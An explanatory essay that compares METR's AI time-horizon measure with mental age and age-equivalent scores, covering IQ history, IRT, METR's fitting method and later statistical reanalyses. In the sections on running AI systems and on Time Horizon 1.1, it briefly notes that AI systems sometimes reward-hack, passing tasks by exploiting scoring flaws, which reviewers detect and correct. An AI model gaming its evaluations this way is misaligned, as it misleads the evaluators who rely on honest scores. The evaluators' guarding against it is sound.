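# Do AI time horizons share the flaws of age-equivalent scores?

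## Mental age, IQ and human task time: the measures compared

An age-equivalent score describes a test result by the age at which that result is typical. A six-year-old who does as well on a vocabulary test as the typical eight-year-old has an age-equivalent score of eight years. The best-known example is mental age, which psychologists began using in 1908 to report intelligence test results. The first IQs were mental ages divided by actual ages.

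A time horizon describes an AI system by the length of the tasks it can just about manage, where length means the time skilled people need to do them. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, introduced the measure in March 2025, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the horizons of leading systems. Time horizons appeal for much the same reason as mental ages, since most people have a fair idea of what an eight-year-old can do and of how much work two hours is. Psychologists nevertheless dropped the mental-age ratio in the middle of the twentieth century, and time horizons resemble mental ages closely enough that the same complaints might apply to them.

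### From mental age to the modern IQ

*Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* recounts that the French psychologist Alfred Binet needed a way to tell whether children who were failing at school had an intellectual disability or a behavioural problem. He and his colleague Théodore Simon published their first scale in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (1905). It had thirty short tasks in rough order of difficulty, but did not assign them to ages.

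The 1908 revision of Binet's test assigned items to ages. Binet placed each item by looking at how the share of children who passed it rose from one age to the next. If about two thirds to three quarters of normal seven-year-olds passed an item, it became a seven-year item. In the 1911 version, the last before Binet's death, repeating five digits was an eight-year item and naming the months in order was a nine-year item.

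An examiner began at a level where the child passed every item and worked upward until the child passed none. In the Stanford-Binet, the American version that the psychologist Lewis Terman published in 1916, each level from age three to age ten had six items, each worth two months. If a child passed every item through the eight-year level, three of the nine-year items and one of the ten-year items, the four extra items added eight months, so her mental age was eight years and eight months.

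Terman dropped Binet's pass rate. Over three rounds, he moved items to higher or lower ages and made the marking stricter or more lenient, until the median child of each age had a mental age equal to her real one. The German psychologist William Stern had already defined mental age in much the same way. *The importance of low IQ to early diagnosis of autism* quotes his definition, in which a given mental age means that a child's intelligence is "equivalent to the average intelligence of the children of the age stated".

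A mental age alone does not tell anyone whether a child is ahead or behind. Binet subtracted the child's actual age from it. Stern thought subtraction too crude and in 1912 proposed a division instead, as Heinemann (2023) recounts in *Almost Forgotten Research Contexts*. A lag of two years is a much bigger matter at four than at twelve: a four-year-old with a mental age of two has a quotient of 0.5, a twelve-year-old with a mental age of ten has one of 0.83. Stern, in *The Theory of the Constancy of Intelligence*, later described the quotient as a kind of constant belonging to the individual. Mental age goes up as a child grows, and the quotient ought to stay roughly where it is. Terman stated it as a percentage, which gives the ratio IQ in its familiar form:

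ratio IQ = (mental age ÷ actual age) × 100

A six-year-old at the eight-year level has a ratio IQ of 133.

The ratio IQ formula goes wrong for adults. Average test performance levels off in the teens while age keeps rising, so an ordinary person's quotient would start to fall. If the typical 16-year-old and the typical 32-year-old do equally well, both have a mental age of 16, and the 32-year-old has a ratio IQ of 50. Examiners can work around this by capping the age used in the formula at about 16.

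In 1939 David Wechsler, an American psychologist who wanted a test suitable for adults, introduced a deviation quotient. According to the encyclopedia entry *Wechsler, David*, it compared people with their peers and did not use a mental age. To calculate a modern deviation score, the examiner looks up how a result ranks among people of the same age, finds the point on a bell curve with that rank, and converts it to a scale where the average is 100 and one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is 15 points. Someone who does better than 84 per cent of her age group is one standard deviation above the average, so she scores 115.

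The Stanford-Binet went only halfway when its turn came in 1960. Ruf (2003), in *Use of the SB5 in the Assessment of High Abilities*, gives the formula:

revised IQ = (ratio IQ − average ratio IQ at that age) × K + 100

K is a number close to 1 that the test's developers set to keep the spread of scores near 16 points at each age. With an average of 100 and a K of 0.9, a ratio IQ of 130 becomes 127. The calculation still used mental age, so Ruf calls the result a "modified ratio IQ". The test switched to scores based on rank only in its fourth edition, in 1986.

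Psychologists stopped basing IQ on mental age but kept using age equivalents. The fifth edition of the Stanford-Binet, from 2003, includes them alongside deviation scores, and Ruf recommends them for purposes such as deciding which children to teach together.

### Reading a test result as an age

Many later tests do not tie single items to ages at all. The examiner counts the correct answers, which gives a raw score, and looks up the age at which that raw score is the median. Pearson's *Interpretation problems of age and grade equivalents* gives four entries from the norms of the PPVT-III, a picture vocabulary test:

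| Raw score | Age-equivalent score |
|---|---|
| 50 | 4 years 0 months |
| 55 | 4 years 4 months |
| 165 | 16 years 4 months |
| 170 | 18 years 2 months |

Five more correct answers raise a small child's age equivalent by four months and a teenager's by twenty-two. Young children learn words quickly, so the typical raw score rises steeply in the early years and then levels off. The typical 18-year-old gets only a handful more answers right than the typical 16-year-old. Pearson, which publishes tests of this kind, advises against using age equivalents for diagnosis or placement.

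### Human time and the time horizon

Most AI benchmarks report the share of tasks a system solves, which makes it hard to compare systems of very different strength. Weak systems fail nearly every task on a hard benchmark, and strong systems solve nearly every task on an easy one. Human time, the time a task takes a person, puts tasks of all sizes on one scale. METR measures it for most of its tasks by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt them and averaging the times of those who succeed. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each system's successes and failures to estimate its 50% time horizon, the human time at which it should succeed half the time.

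GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The figure measures task difficulty, though it is easily misread as the time for which GPT-5 can keep working. When AI agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people.

For both Binet's scale and the time horizon, researchers first try the items on people and label each item in units of time. The test-taker's score is then roughly the label of the hardest items it can handle. Both methods use a pass rate, but at different steps. Binet labelled items according to the share of children of a given age who passed them. METR scores an AI system by finding the human task time at which its chance of success drops to 50%, or to 80% for a stricter horizon.

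However, age is a property of the test-taker, while human time is a property of the task. A mental age of eight puts a child on a level with eight-year-olds. A two-hour horizon doesn't correspond to any such group of people, because the same programmer, with no change in ability, can need ten minutes for one task, two hours for another and a full day for a third. Higher age norms come from more able people, whereas longer human times come from giving harder tasks to people of roughly constant skill.

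A time horizon is comparable to mental age rather than IQ, because Stern's quotient divides mental age by the test-taker's actual age and the horizon calculation has no equivalent divisor.

No direct comparison of mental age with the time horizon seems to be in print. The closest is an August 2026 essay by Gregory Lewis, which matched each common AI measure with a human one. He paired benchmark scores with exam marks, prediction errors with reaction times, and IQ with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. He paired time horizons with research on how long people take to answer test items. He suggested that these times grow exponentially as items get harder for the people answering them, in which case horizons could rise exponentially while ability rises steadily. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2026) mentions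 mental age as the idea behind the Binet-Simon scale, in a history of intelligence tests for people and machines.

### Scales, log-odds and item response theory

What we can conclude from a score depends on its type of scale. An ordinal scale gives only a ranking, such as the order in which runners finish a race, without the margins between them. Binet thought mental tests gave this kind of ranking, and concluded, in a passage that McGraw Hill reproduces, that "we do not measure, we classify". He wrote that a person who can repeat seven digits comes after one who can repeat eight and before those who can repeat six.

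On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as a rise from 20 to 30. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so multiples are meaningful. A four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre plank, but 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10.

Age and working time are both ratio scales, so two hours is exactly twice one hour. This doesn't imply that the ability behind a two-hour horizon is twice the ability behind a one-hour horizon, or that it is greater by any particular amount. The mistake is easy to make because the unit is familiar. Pearson says that age equivalents form neither a ratio nor an interval scale and should not be added, subtracted or averaged.

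An order-preserving transformation changes the numbers on a scale without changing how they rank, though it may change the gaps between them. For example, four AI systems with horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours score 0, 1, 2 and 3 if each horizon is replaced by the number of doublings needed to reach it from one hour. The gaps between systems grow when measured in hours but are equal when measured in doublings. If the systems came out a year apart, progress speeds up on the first scale and holds steady on the second. Both scales rank the systems identically, so the ranking cannot be used to decide which description of progress is right.

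Statisticians often convert success rates to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, a rate of 73% has log-odds of about 1, and a rate of 88% about 2. Raising the log-odds from 0 to 1 therefore adds about 23 percentage points to the success rate, while raising them from 1 to 2 adds about 15, and each further increase of 1 adds fewer as the rate nears 100%.

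The simplest measure of an item's difficulty is the share of people who get it right, as *Binet's Error* explains. That share depends on who happens to sit the test. Item response theory (IRT) deals with the problem by estimating the difficulty of the items and the ability of the test-takers together, from the whole record of successes and failures. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the rule is

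log-odds of success = ability − difficulty

so that a person of ability 3 has a 50% chance on an item of difficulty 3 and a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 2. The model assumes that every item separates strong from weak test-takers equally sharply. Other IRT models drop the assumption and multiply the difference by a slope that varies from item to item. The curve behind a time horizon belongs to the same family, with the logarithm of human time in the place of difficulty.

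Rasch ability has equal units in the sense that each extra unit multiplies the odds of success on every item by the same factor, about 2.7. The model does not justify the further claim that each unit represents the same amount of programming skill or intelligence.

### The flaws in question

The vocabulary norms illustrate how age equivalents can have unequal units. One month of age-equivalent score represents slightly more than one correct answer around age four, but less than a quarter of one around age seventeen. Correct answers may not represent equal amounts of vocabulary either, but a month can hardly be a constant unit of vocabulary if the number of correct answers it represents shrinks this much. For time horizons, the question is whether going from one hour to two takes the same gain in ability as going from eight hours to nine, or perhaps from eight to sixteen.

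The word "equivalent" can also mislead. A six-year-old with a mental age of eight has reached the same total as the typical eight-year-old, possibly by passing different items, so the score doesn't show that she thinks like one. The subtitle of *Binet's Error* counts against that reading, because it attributes growth with age and differences between individuals to different mechanisms. Similarly, METR rejects the reading that a system with an eight-hour horizon can do an employee's day of work. The people whose times METR uses come to a task with little background knowledge, like a new hire, and the tasks are tidier than most paid work.

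Age equivalents lose their meaning at the upper end. No age group has a typical score as high as a gifted adult's, so she cannot be assigned an age. Some publishers stop well before that point, and one writing test that Pearson mentions gives no age equivalents after age 12. Time horizon measurements have also reached a limit. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The two limits may have different causes. Typical performance levels off with age, and testing more adults will not change that, but evaluators can try to fix a shortage of long tasks.

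Ratios and growth rates raise a problem beyond the three complaints. Stern's quotient could mean the same thing at every age only if mental ages stayed in proportion as children grew. Much of the discussion of AI progress focuses on the doubling time, the calendar time in which the best systems' time horizon doubles. A doubling of human time is well defined because time has a true zero, but timing people at their work does not provide the ratio scale needed to define a doubling of ability.

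## How a time horizon is calculated

METR still uses the procedure from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), though it has since changed many of the tasks.

### Tasks and human times

The 2025 collection had 170 tasks from three suites. Kwa and colleagues wrote 66 of them, called "software atomic actions", to cover single steps in a developer's work that take 1 to 30 seconds. One is to pick out the shell script from four files, which takes people about three seconds. Early systems such as GPT-2, from 2019, fail almost all longer tasks, so they would have no measurable horizon without these short ones.

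Another 97 tasks came from HCAST, a set of software tasks that METR had already built, and range from one minute to 30 hours long. The other seven came from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems in machine learning, and are each counted as eight hours long. In a typical task of about an hour, the test-taker gets some example files, works out the rules that turn one data format into another, and writes a script that applies them. In an eight-hour task, the test-taker has to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast.

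A long task has to be one coherent piece of work. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up and finish in an hour. Debugging a complex system counts as a long task, since each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

METR gives the people it hires the same instructions and tools as the AI systems and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The 2025 paper drew on more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of n values. For times of 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 70. The geometric mean suits a scale of doublings, because 30 minutes is one halving below 60 and 120 is one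 doubling above it. It also gives less weight to one very slow person than the ordinary average does.

METR's calculation leaves out failed human attempts, and on HCAST and RE-Bench only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. If the people who failed would have needed longer than those who finished, the human times are too short, and so are the horizons calculated from them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for the failures raises horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. This makes sense because multiplying all the human times by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate.

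METR has no usable human times for some tasks, which may be because too few people succeeded or because the task is too long for METR to pay several professionals to do it. It instead uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while testing the task for faults. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, reports that experts' estimates make up 29 per cent of the human times. The curve-fitting treats an estimate and a geometric mean of four timings as equally exact.

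### Running the AI systems

An AI system here means a language model and its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and returns the results of its actions. The scaffold can affect the score. When METR changed its testing software in January 2026, it compared the old and new software on the same tasks, and two of the five models tested, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software.

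A system can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so METR runs it several times per task, about eight times in the 2025 paper and, more recently, six. Each run is counted as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, such as the speed of a program, a run succeeds when it reaches a threshold set at a human level. For HCAST, the threshold is the target the human participants were trying to reach, and for RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers look for reward hacking, in which a system gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and correct the results when they find it.

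METR groups similar tasks into families. A system that can do one task in a family can probably do the others, so sixteen similar tasks provide less information than sixteen unrelated ones. METR therefore divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family. In a family of sixteen, each task gets a quarter of its full weight, so the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

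### The formula and a worked example

METR assumes that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises:

log-odds of success = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here t is the human time of the task, h is the system's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Logarithms to base 2 count doublings, so the bracket is the number of doublings between the task and the horizon. If t equals h, the bracket and the log-odds are both zero, so the chance of success is 50%. METR fits the curve separately for each system using logistic regression, the standard method, which finds the h and β that make the system's record of successes and failures most probable.

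The average slope on the original suite was roughly 0.6, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). For a system with this slope and a horizon of 120 minutes, the formula gives:

| Human time | Doublings below the horizon | Log-odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3 | 1.8 | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 2 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 1 hour | 1 | 0.6 | 65% |
| 2 hours | 0 | 0 | 50% |
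| 4 hours | −1 | −0.6 | 35% |
| 8 hours | −2 | −1.2 | 23% |

The success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. This system succeeds on almost a quarter of tasks four times as long as its horizon, and it fails on one in seven tasks that take a person fifteen minutes.

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. A success rate of 80% has log-odds of 1.39, and 1.39 divided by 0.6 is 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 2.31 doublings below 120 minutes, or about 24 minutes. That is a fifth of the 50% horizon, in line with the 2025 paper, where 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% ones. By the same arithmetic, the 99% horizon would be about 36 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and one or two faulty tasks could greatly change the result.

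A slope near zero would mean that human time barely predicts which tasks a system can do. When METR applied the method to existing benchmarks in other domains, it left a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half of the systems had slopes below 0.25. At a slope of 0.25, doubling the human time multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28, compared with 1.82 at a slope of 0.6.

### What the hours refer to

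The formula doesn't include the system's own working time, so the horizon measures neither how long the system can keep working nor how fast it is. Two systems that succeed equally often on the same tasks have the same horizon, even if one takes ten minutes over each task and the other takes ten hours. AI agents are fast partly because they take fewer steps than people do. They often write a program in one go where a person would build it piece by piece, and they have less to look up. A note for METR (2026), written by one of the 2025 paper's main authors, describes the horizon as an amount of serial human labour, meaning work in which each step has to wait for the one before.

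The 50% is also ambiguous, since it could mean that a system always solves half of the tasks at its horizon, or that it solves every task half the time. The results fall between the two. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes GPT-5's horizon on the original suite, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the system again therefore helps only with some tasks, and a user who knows only how long a task takes people can't tell whether it is one of them.

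### Plotting horizons against release dates

METR plots the logarithm of each system's horizon against the date its developer announced it, then fits a straight line to the points. The slope gives the doubling time. In the 2025 paper, GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and the doubling time from 2019 to 2025 was 207 days, or about seven months. METR doesn't use these dates to calculate the horizons, so the formula doesn't force the points to fall on a line.

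METR uses a bootstrap to find out how much a horizon depends on the particular tasks in the suite. It draws 10,000 random samples from the existing data, choosing task families, then tasks within them, then runs, and recalculates the horizon for each sample. The confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results. Tasks that take humans the same time differ widely in how hard they are for AI, and a sample with many easy ones raises the horizons of all systems together. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident in the trend than in any single horizon.

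### One slope or many

The formula is an item response model in which the evaluators set each task's difficulty in advance, using human completion times. If a task takes people eight hours but nearly every AI system solves it, an ordinary item response analysis would rate it as easy. In METR's model it remains an eight-hour task, and the unexpected successes count as noise.

METR's model expresses ability in a unit that people understand. It places ability on the scale of log human time, which anyone can convert back into minutes or hours. In an ordinary IRT model, ability has an arbitrary zero and unit, so a score of 1.7 means nothing to anyone who hasn't studied the scale. Nguyen and Fithian consider anchoring ability to an outside scale the key idea of the time-horizon plot, and cite the Lexile Framework for reading as an earlier example.

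METR gives each system its own slope, so two systems' curves can cross. Suppose a second system has a 50% horizon of 100 minutes, shorter than that of the system in the table, and a steeper slope of 1.0. Its 80% horizon is about 38 minutes, compared with 24 minutes for the system in the table. Which system ranks as more capable therefore depends on the success rate used to compare them.

In a 2026 research note for METR on how modelling choices affect the results, Alexander Barry examined the alternative of using one slope for all systems. With a shared slope the curves never cross, so a system that is ahead at 50% is ahead at every success rate. The 80% horizon becomes a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, about a fifth if the slope is 0.6, and adds no information about a particular system beyond the 50% horizon. The formula then has the form of the Rasch model, with β log₂ h as the ability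 and β log₂ t as the difficulty.

Barry compared a shared slope with separate slopes for each system by cross-validation, which means fitting a model to part of the data and checking its predictions on the rest. One of his measures was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted chance of success and the outcome. A prediction of 80% scores 0.04 if the system succeeds and 0.64 if it fails, so lower scores are better. The shared slope predicted the held-back results better than separate slopes did. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison and found that the shared slope did better on all but one of twelve measures. Their data covered 26 AI systems, so separate slopes require 52 fitted numbers, while a shared slope requires only 27. The extra 25 were probably fitting noise to a large extent.

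Barry also tried replacing each system's logistic curve with a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces, but this did no better than the shared slope. Reasonable models that predict about equally well can still give quite different horizons, especially for the strongest systems. Small technical choices can also change the estimates. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20 per cent and had a smaller effect on older ones. Recent systems fail few of the tasks, so there is less evidence about where their curves cross 50%, and the horizons depend more on assumptions.

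### Versions of the suite and current horizons

METR published the first major revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removed 15 and changed 53, for a total of 228 tasks in 79 families. Most of the removals and changes dealt with confusing instructions, scoring errors, or tasks that were easy to reward-hack. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but people had been timed on only five of the 31, and the times for the rest were estimates.

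METR measured 14 systems again. Five of them show the range of the changes, with horizons in minutes as METR published them in January, before the regularization correction:

| System | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | 95% interval, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
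| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

GPT-5's time horizon rose by more than an hour although the model itself had not changed. Most of the differences between the old and new horizons came from the new mix of tasks and chance variation between runs, and a smaller part came from the new testing software. The new horizons mostly fall within the old confidence intervals, but the changes were not random in direction. GPT-4's horizon fell while those of newer systems rose, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things.

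Adding more long tasks narrowed the intervals for strong systems. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times its horizon on the original suite to 2.3 times on the new one. The intervals widened again for the next systems, because they were stronger. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives it a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the figure literally. An interval that wide cannot distinguish a system that can do tasks lasting most of a working day from one that can do tasks lasting more than a working week.

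METR moved to harder tasks in November 2026. Some of the new tasks have estimated human times far beyond those in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models are rapidly getting better at the skills used in AI research and development, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. The paper also uses a capability index, MCI, which has its own statistical model.

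The update also includes open-ended tasks, where success is a matter of judgement. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers marked them and found none useful. In another, the systems graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Such tasks are hard to fit into the horizon formula, which requires a clear success or failure for each run and a measure of how long each task takes a human.

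## Whether equal steps on the scale are equal steps in ability

In the vocabulary norms, a year of age-equivalent score represents a smaller and smaller difference in ability as growth slows. This also makes comparisons between groups misleading, because a constant gap in ability becomes a wider gap in years.

Psychologists may have made this mistake for decades. In the early 1900s they noticed that children's results on Binet's tests spread out with age, and it became common wisdom that differences in mental ability grow with age too. The idea is plausible, since strong pupils might keep pulling ahead of weak ones, but the usual evidence for it came from scales based on age or school grade. When researchers later applied IRT to similar data, the spread mostly stayed constant or shrank.

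### A constant gap that seems to widen

*Grade Equivalent and IRT Representations of Growth* (Schulz and Nicewander, 1997) showed that both pictures can come from the same pupils. It uses grade equivalents, which are age-equivalent scores with school grades in place of ages. A pupil with a grade equivalent of 5 does as well as the typical fifth-grader.

Their pupils were imaginary, which let them decide in advance how ability develops. They gave ability, written θ, a standard deviation of exactly 1 in all twelve grades, so the spread of ability never changes. Average ability rises every year but by less each time, from a little over 1 unit between the first and second grades to about 0.4 between the eleventh and twelfth. Published IRT studies had found roughly this pattern in real pupils. Schulz and Nicewander then matched the average ability in each grade to that grade's number and fitted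 a curve to the points:

G = 0.57 + 0.5θ + 0.08θ²

G is the grade equivalent. The squared term bends the curve upward, so a unit of ability is worth more grades at the top than at the bottom:

| Ability (θ) | Grade equivalent (G) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 1.89 |
| 9 | 11.55 |
| 10 | 13.57 |

The average first-grader has an ability of about 1 and the average twelfth-grader about 9. A one-unit lead in ability puts a pupil three quarters of a grade ahead of the average in the first grade and two grades ahead in the twelfth. The standard deviation of grade equivalents rises from 0.68 in the first grade to 2.0 in the twelfth.

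The spread of grade equivalents increases because the conversion curve gets steeper. The curve's slope is the number of grades that one more unit of ability adds at a given point. It equals 0.5 + 0.16θ, which is 0.66 for the average first-grader and 1.94 for the average twelfth-grader. The spread of grade equivalents is approximately the spread of ability multiplied by this slope. Since the spread of ability is 1 throughout, the slopes are close to the spreads of 0.68 and 2.0. The slope rises because the average pupil gains less ability per grade as growth slows, so each unit of ability covers more grades.

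Schulz and Nicewander also tried a second method, which assigned each level of ability the grade where it was most likely to occur. The spreads for grades 3 to 8 were almost the same, so the result hardly depends on the choice of a quadratic curve. If the same pupils all sit one test and are scored by the number of correct answers, the spread is instead widest in the middle grades, because the test is too hard to separate the youngest pupils and too easy to separate the oldest. All of these scales rank the pupils identically. An imaginary population can't show which pattern holds for real children, and Schulz and Nicewander doubted that anyone could find out from scores that only rank people.

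### The same effect in height

A centimetre is the same length at every age, so height shows what an age scale does to a quantity measured in equal units. Schulz and Nicewander took the heights of 160 American boys from the Fels Longitudinal Growth Study, measured close to each birthday from the third to the eighteenth, and converted each height to the age at which it is typical.

| Age | Average height (cm) | Standard deviation (cm) | Standard deviation (age-equivalent years) |
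|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.4 | 3.4 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 139.8 | 5.8 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 150.5 | 6.5 | 1.1 |
| 14 | 164.7 | 7.9 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 175.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| 18 | 178.1 | 6.5 | 3.9 |

The spread in the boys' heights is 6.5 cm at age 12, rises to 7.9 cm when some boys have finished their growth spurt and others have yet to start, and returns to 6.5 cm by 18 as the late starters catch up. In age-equivalent years, the spread never falls, and it more than triples between 12 and 18. The average boy grows 6.8 cm between his twelfth and thirteenth birthdays but only 1 cm between his seventeenth and eighteenth, so one centimetre corresponds to less than two months of growth at 12 and a year at 17.

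The exact figure of 3.9 years depends on a guess. Tall 18-year-olds are taller than the average man, so Schulz and Nicewander had to extend the growth curve to age 25 and assign an age of 25 to anyone taller than its maximum. A different extension would change the figure, but the flattening of growth would still stretch the scale.

A growing spread in age equivalents can reflect a real increase in variation. Between ages 3 and 10, boys' average height rises steadily and the spread nearly doubles in both centimetres and years. Someone who saw only the age equivalents could not distinguish this increase from the later one, which arises because boys of different ages become more alike in height.

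### Converting horizons to ability

A time horizon can go through the same test, with ability on one side of the conversion and human time on the other. If all systems share one slope, ability in METR's formula equals β log₂ h. Solving for the horizon gives

h = 2^(ability ÷ β)

With a slope of 0.6, each extra unit of ability multiplies the horizon by about 3.2. The same one-unit improvement would therefore add about 22 minutes to a 10-minute horizon and about 22 hours to a 10-hour horizon.

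The slope of this conversion is proportional to the horizon. In the imaginary school, the slope tripled over twelve grades. Here it increases roughly 20,000-fold between GPT-2's horizon of two seconds and Claude Opus 4.6's of about 12 hours. In raw hours, then, time horizons have the same flaw as age scores, but much more severely. Going from one hour to two takes 0.6 units of ability, while going from eight to nine takes only 0.1.

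On a logarithmic axis the distortion disappears. Every doubling takes 0.6 units of ability, so the step from eight hours to sixteen equals the step from one to two. METR's usual plot has such an axis, but the equality comes from an assumption in the formula, that each doubling of human time makes tasks harder for AI by the same amount. To drop the assumption, one can put an unspecified rising function f in place of the straight line:

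log-odds of success = ability − β f(log₂ t)

If f is a straight line, this is METR's formula again. Where f is flat, tasks of quite different lengths are about equally hard, so a small gain in ability moves the horizon across the whole flat stretch. Similarly, a few extra centimetres raise a 17-year-old boy's age-equivalent score for height by several years, because typical height barely changes over those years.

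Grade equivalents have another defect that horizons lack. The typical pupil gains exactly one grade per year by definition, so the scale cannot show whether growth is slowing down or speeding up. Horizons can rise at any rate or fall.

### Is difficulty a straight line in log human time?

Nguyen and Fithian estimated f from METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Barry had fitted a separate spline for each system, but they fitted a single spline for all of them. Their estimate of how difficulty changes with human time therefore uses results from all 26 systems.

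They built two versions. The first only replaces METR's straight line with the shared spline. The second is a full IRT model, in which tasks with the same human time can differ in difficulty and tasks from the same family tend to resemble each other. It also doesn't treat a system's repeated runs on one task as independent, because they mostly agree. In METR's data, 83 per cent of the sets of runs are all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60 per cent expected if runs were independent.

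The fitted curve is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Systems with 4-minute and 15-minute horizons are almost two doublings apart on METR's plot, but in the IRT model their chances of success are similar at every task length.

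The bend appears to be more than noise. In cross-validation, both new versions predicted the held-back results better than the straight line did on all twelve of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from around the time of GPT-4. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems. Most systems individually give too little data to show which curve is better, so the evidence for the bend comes from all of them together.

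*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimated the difficulty of tasks from AI successes and failures alone, then compared the estimates with METR's human times for the 170 tasks of the original suite. A straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time accounted for 81 per cent of the variation, and each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time. The method did not guarantee this agreement, because the human times were not used to estimate difficulty. However, *BRIDGE* fitted only a straight line. Because the tasks run from seconds to many hours, a line can fit well overall even if difficulty hardly changes over four doublings of human time in the middle of the range.

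Liu and colleagues also give a less convincing, theoretical reason to expect a straight line. They assume that IRT ability rises steadily over time, note that the logarithm of the horizon does too, and infer that the two are proportional. But anyone who doubts that equal steps in log horizon are equal steps in ability will also doubt that ability rises steadily.

Even where the line is straight, it describes only the average task of each length. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) summarises a model by Jonas Moss in which a task's difficulty varies around the value predicted from how long it takes humans. Allowing for this variation changed 80% horizons by about a factor of ten. A given two-hour task may well be easier for AI than a given one-hour task, so a system whose horizon has doubled can't necessarily do any given task of twice the length.

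### What METR's plot shows if the line is bent

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the systems' Rasch abilities directly, without converting them to minutes. After they adjusted the zero and unit of the scale, the abilities nearly coincided with METR's log horizons (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). This match was closer than the one between METR's horizons and Nguyen and Fithian's revised horizons.

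A system's ability depends on its results on every task, so a flat stretch covering a few doublings has little effect on it. The stretch has a much larger effect on the human time at which success falls to 50%, because a small change in ability can move that point a long way. Some of the revised horizons lie outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

Equal steps on METR's log axis are therefore nearly equal steps in Rasch ability. Between 2 and 30 minutes, the labels in minutes are the less reliable part of the plot. Both sets of numbers come from the same runs on the same tasks, so their near-perfect match isn't independent support for either. The match does mean that someone comparing gaps between systems loses little by using METR's published horizons on a log scale.

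The result covers tasks of up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same line. The curve could flatten or steepen, and checking the fit of a straight-line model would not reveal the change. Their data predate the much longer tasks in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues.

The human times could also bend the line. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, a bias that cannot be tested with the published data. Suppose the people who did the eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the one-hour tasks. The slower group would have needed sixteen hours for the eight-hour tasks, so METR would count three doublings where a consistent group would give four. Each doubling on METR's scale would then represent more than a doubling of work.

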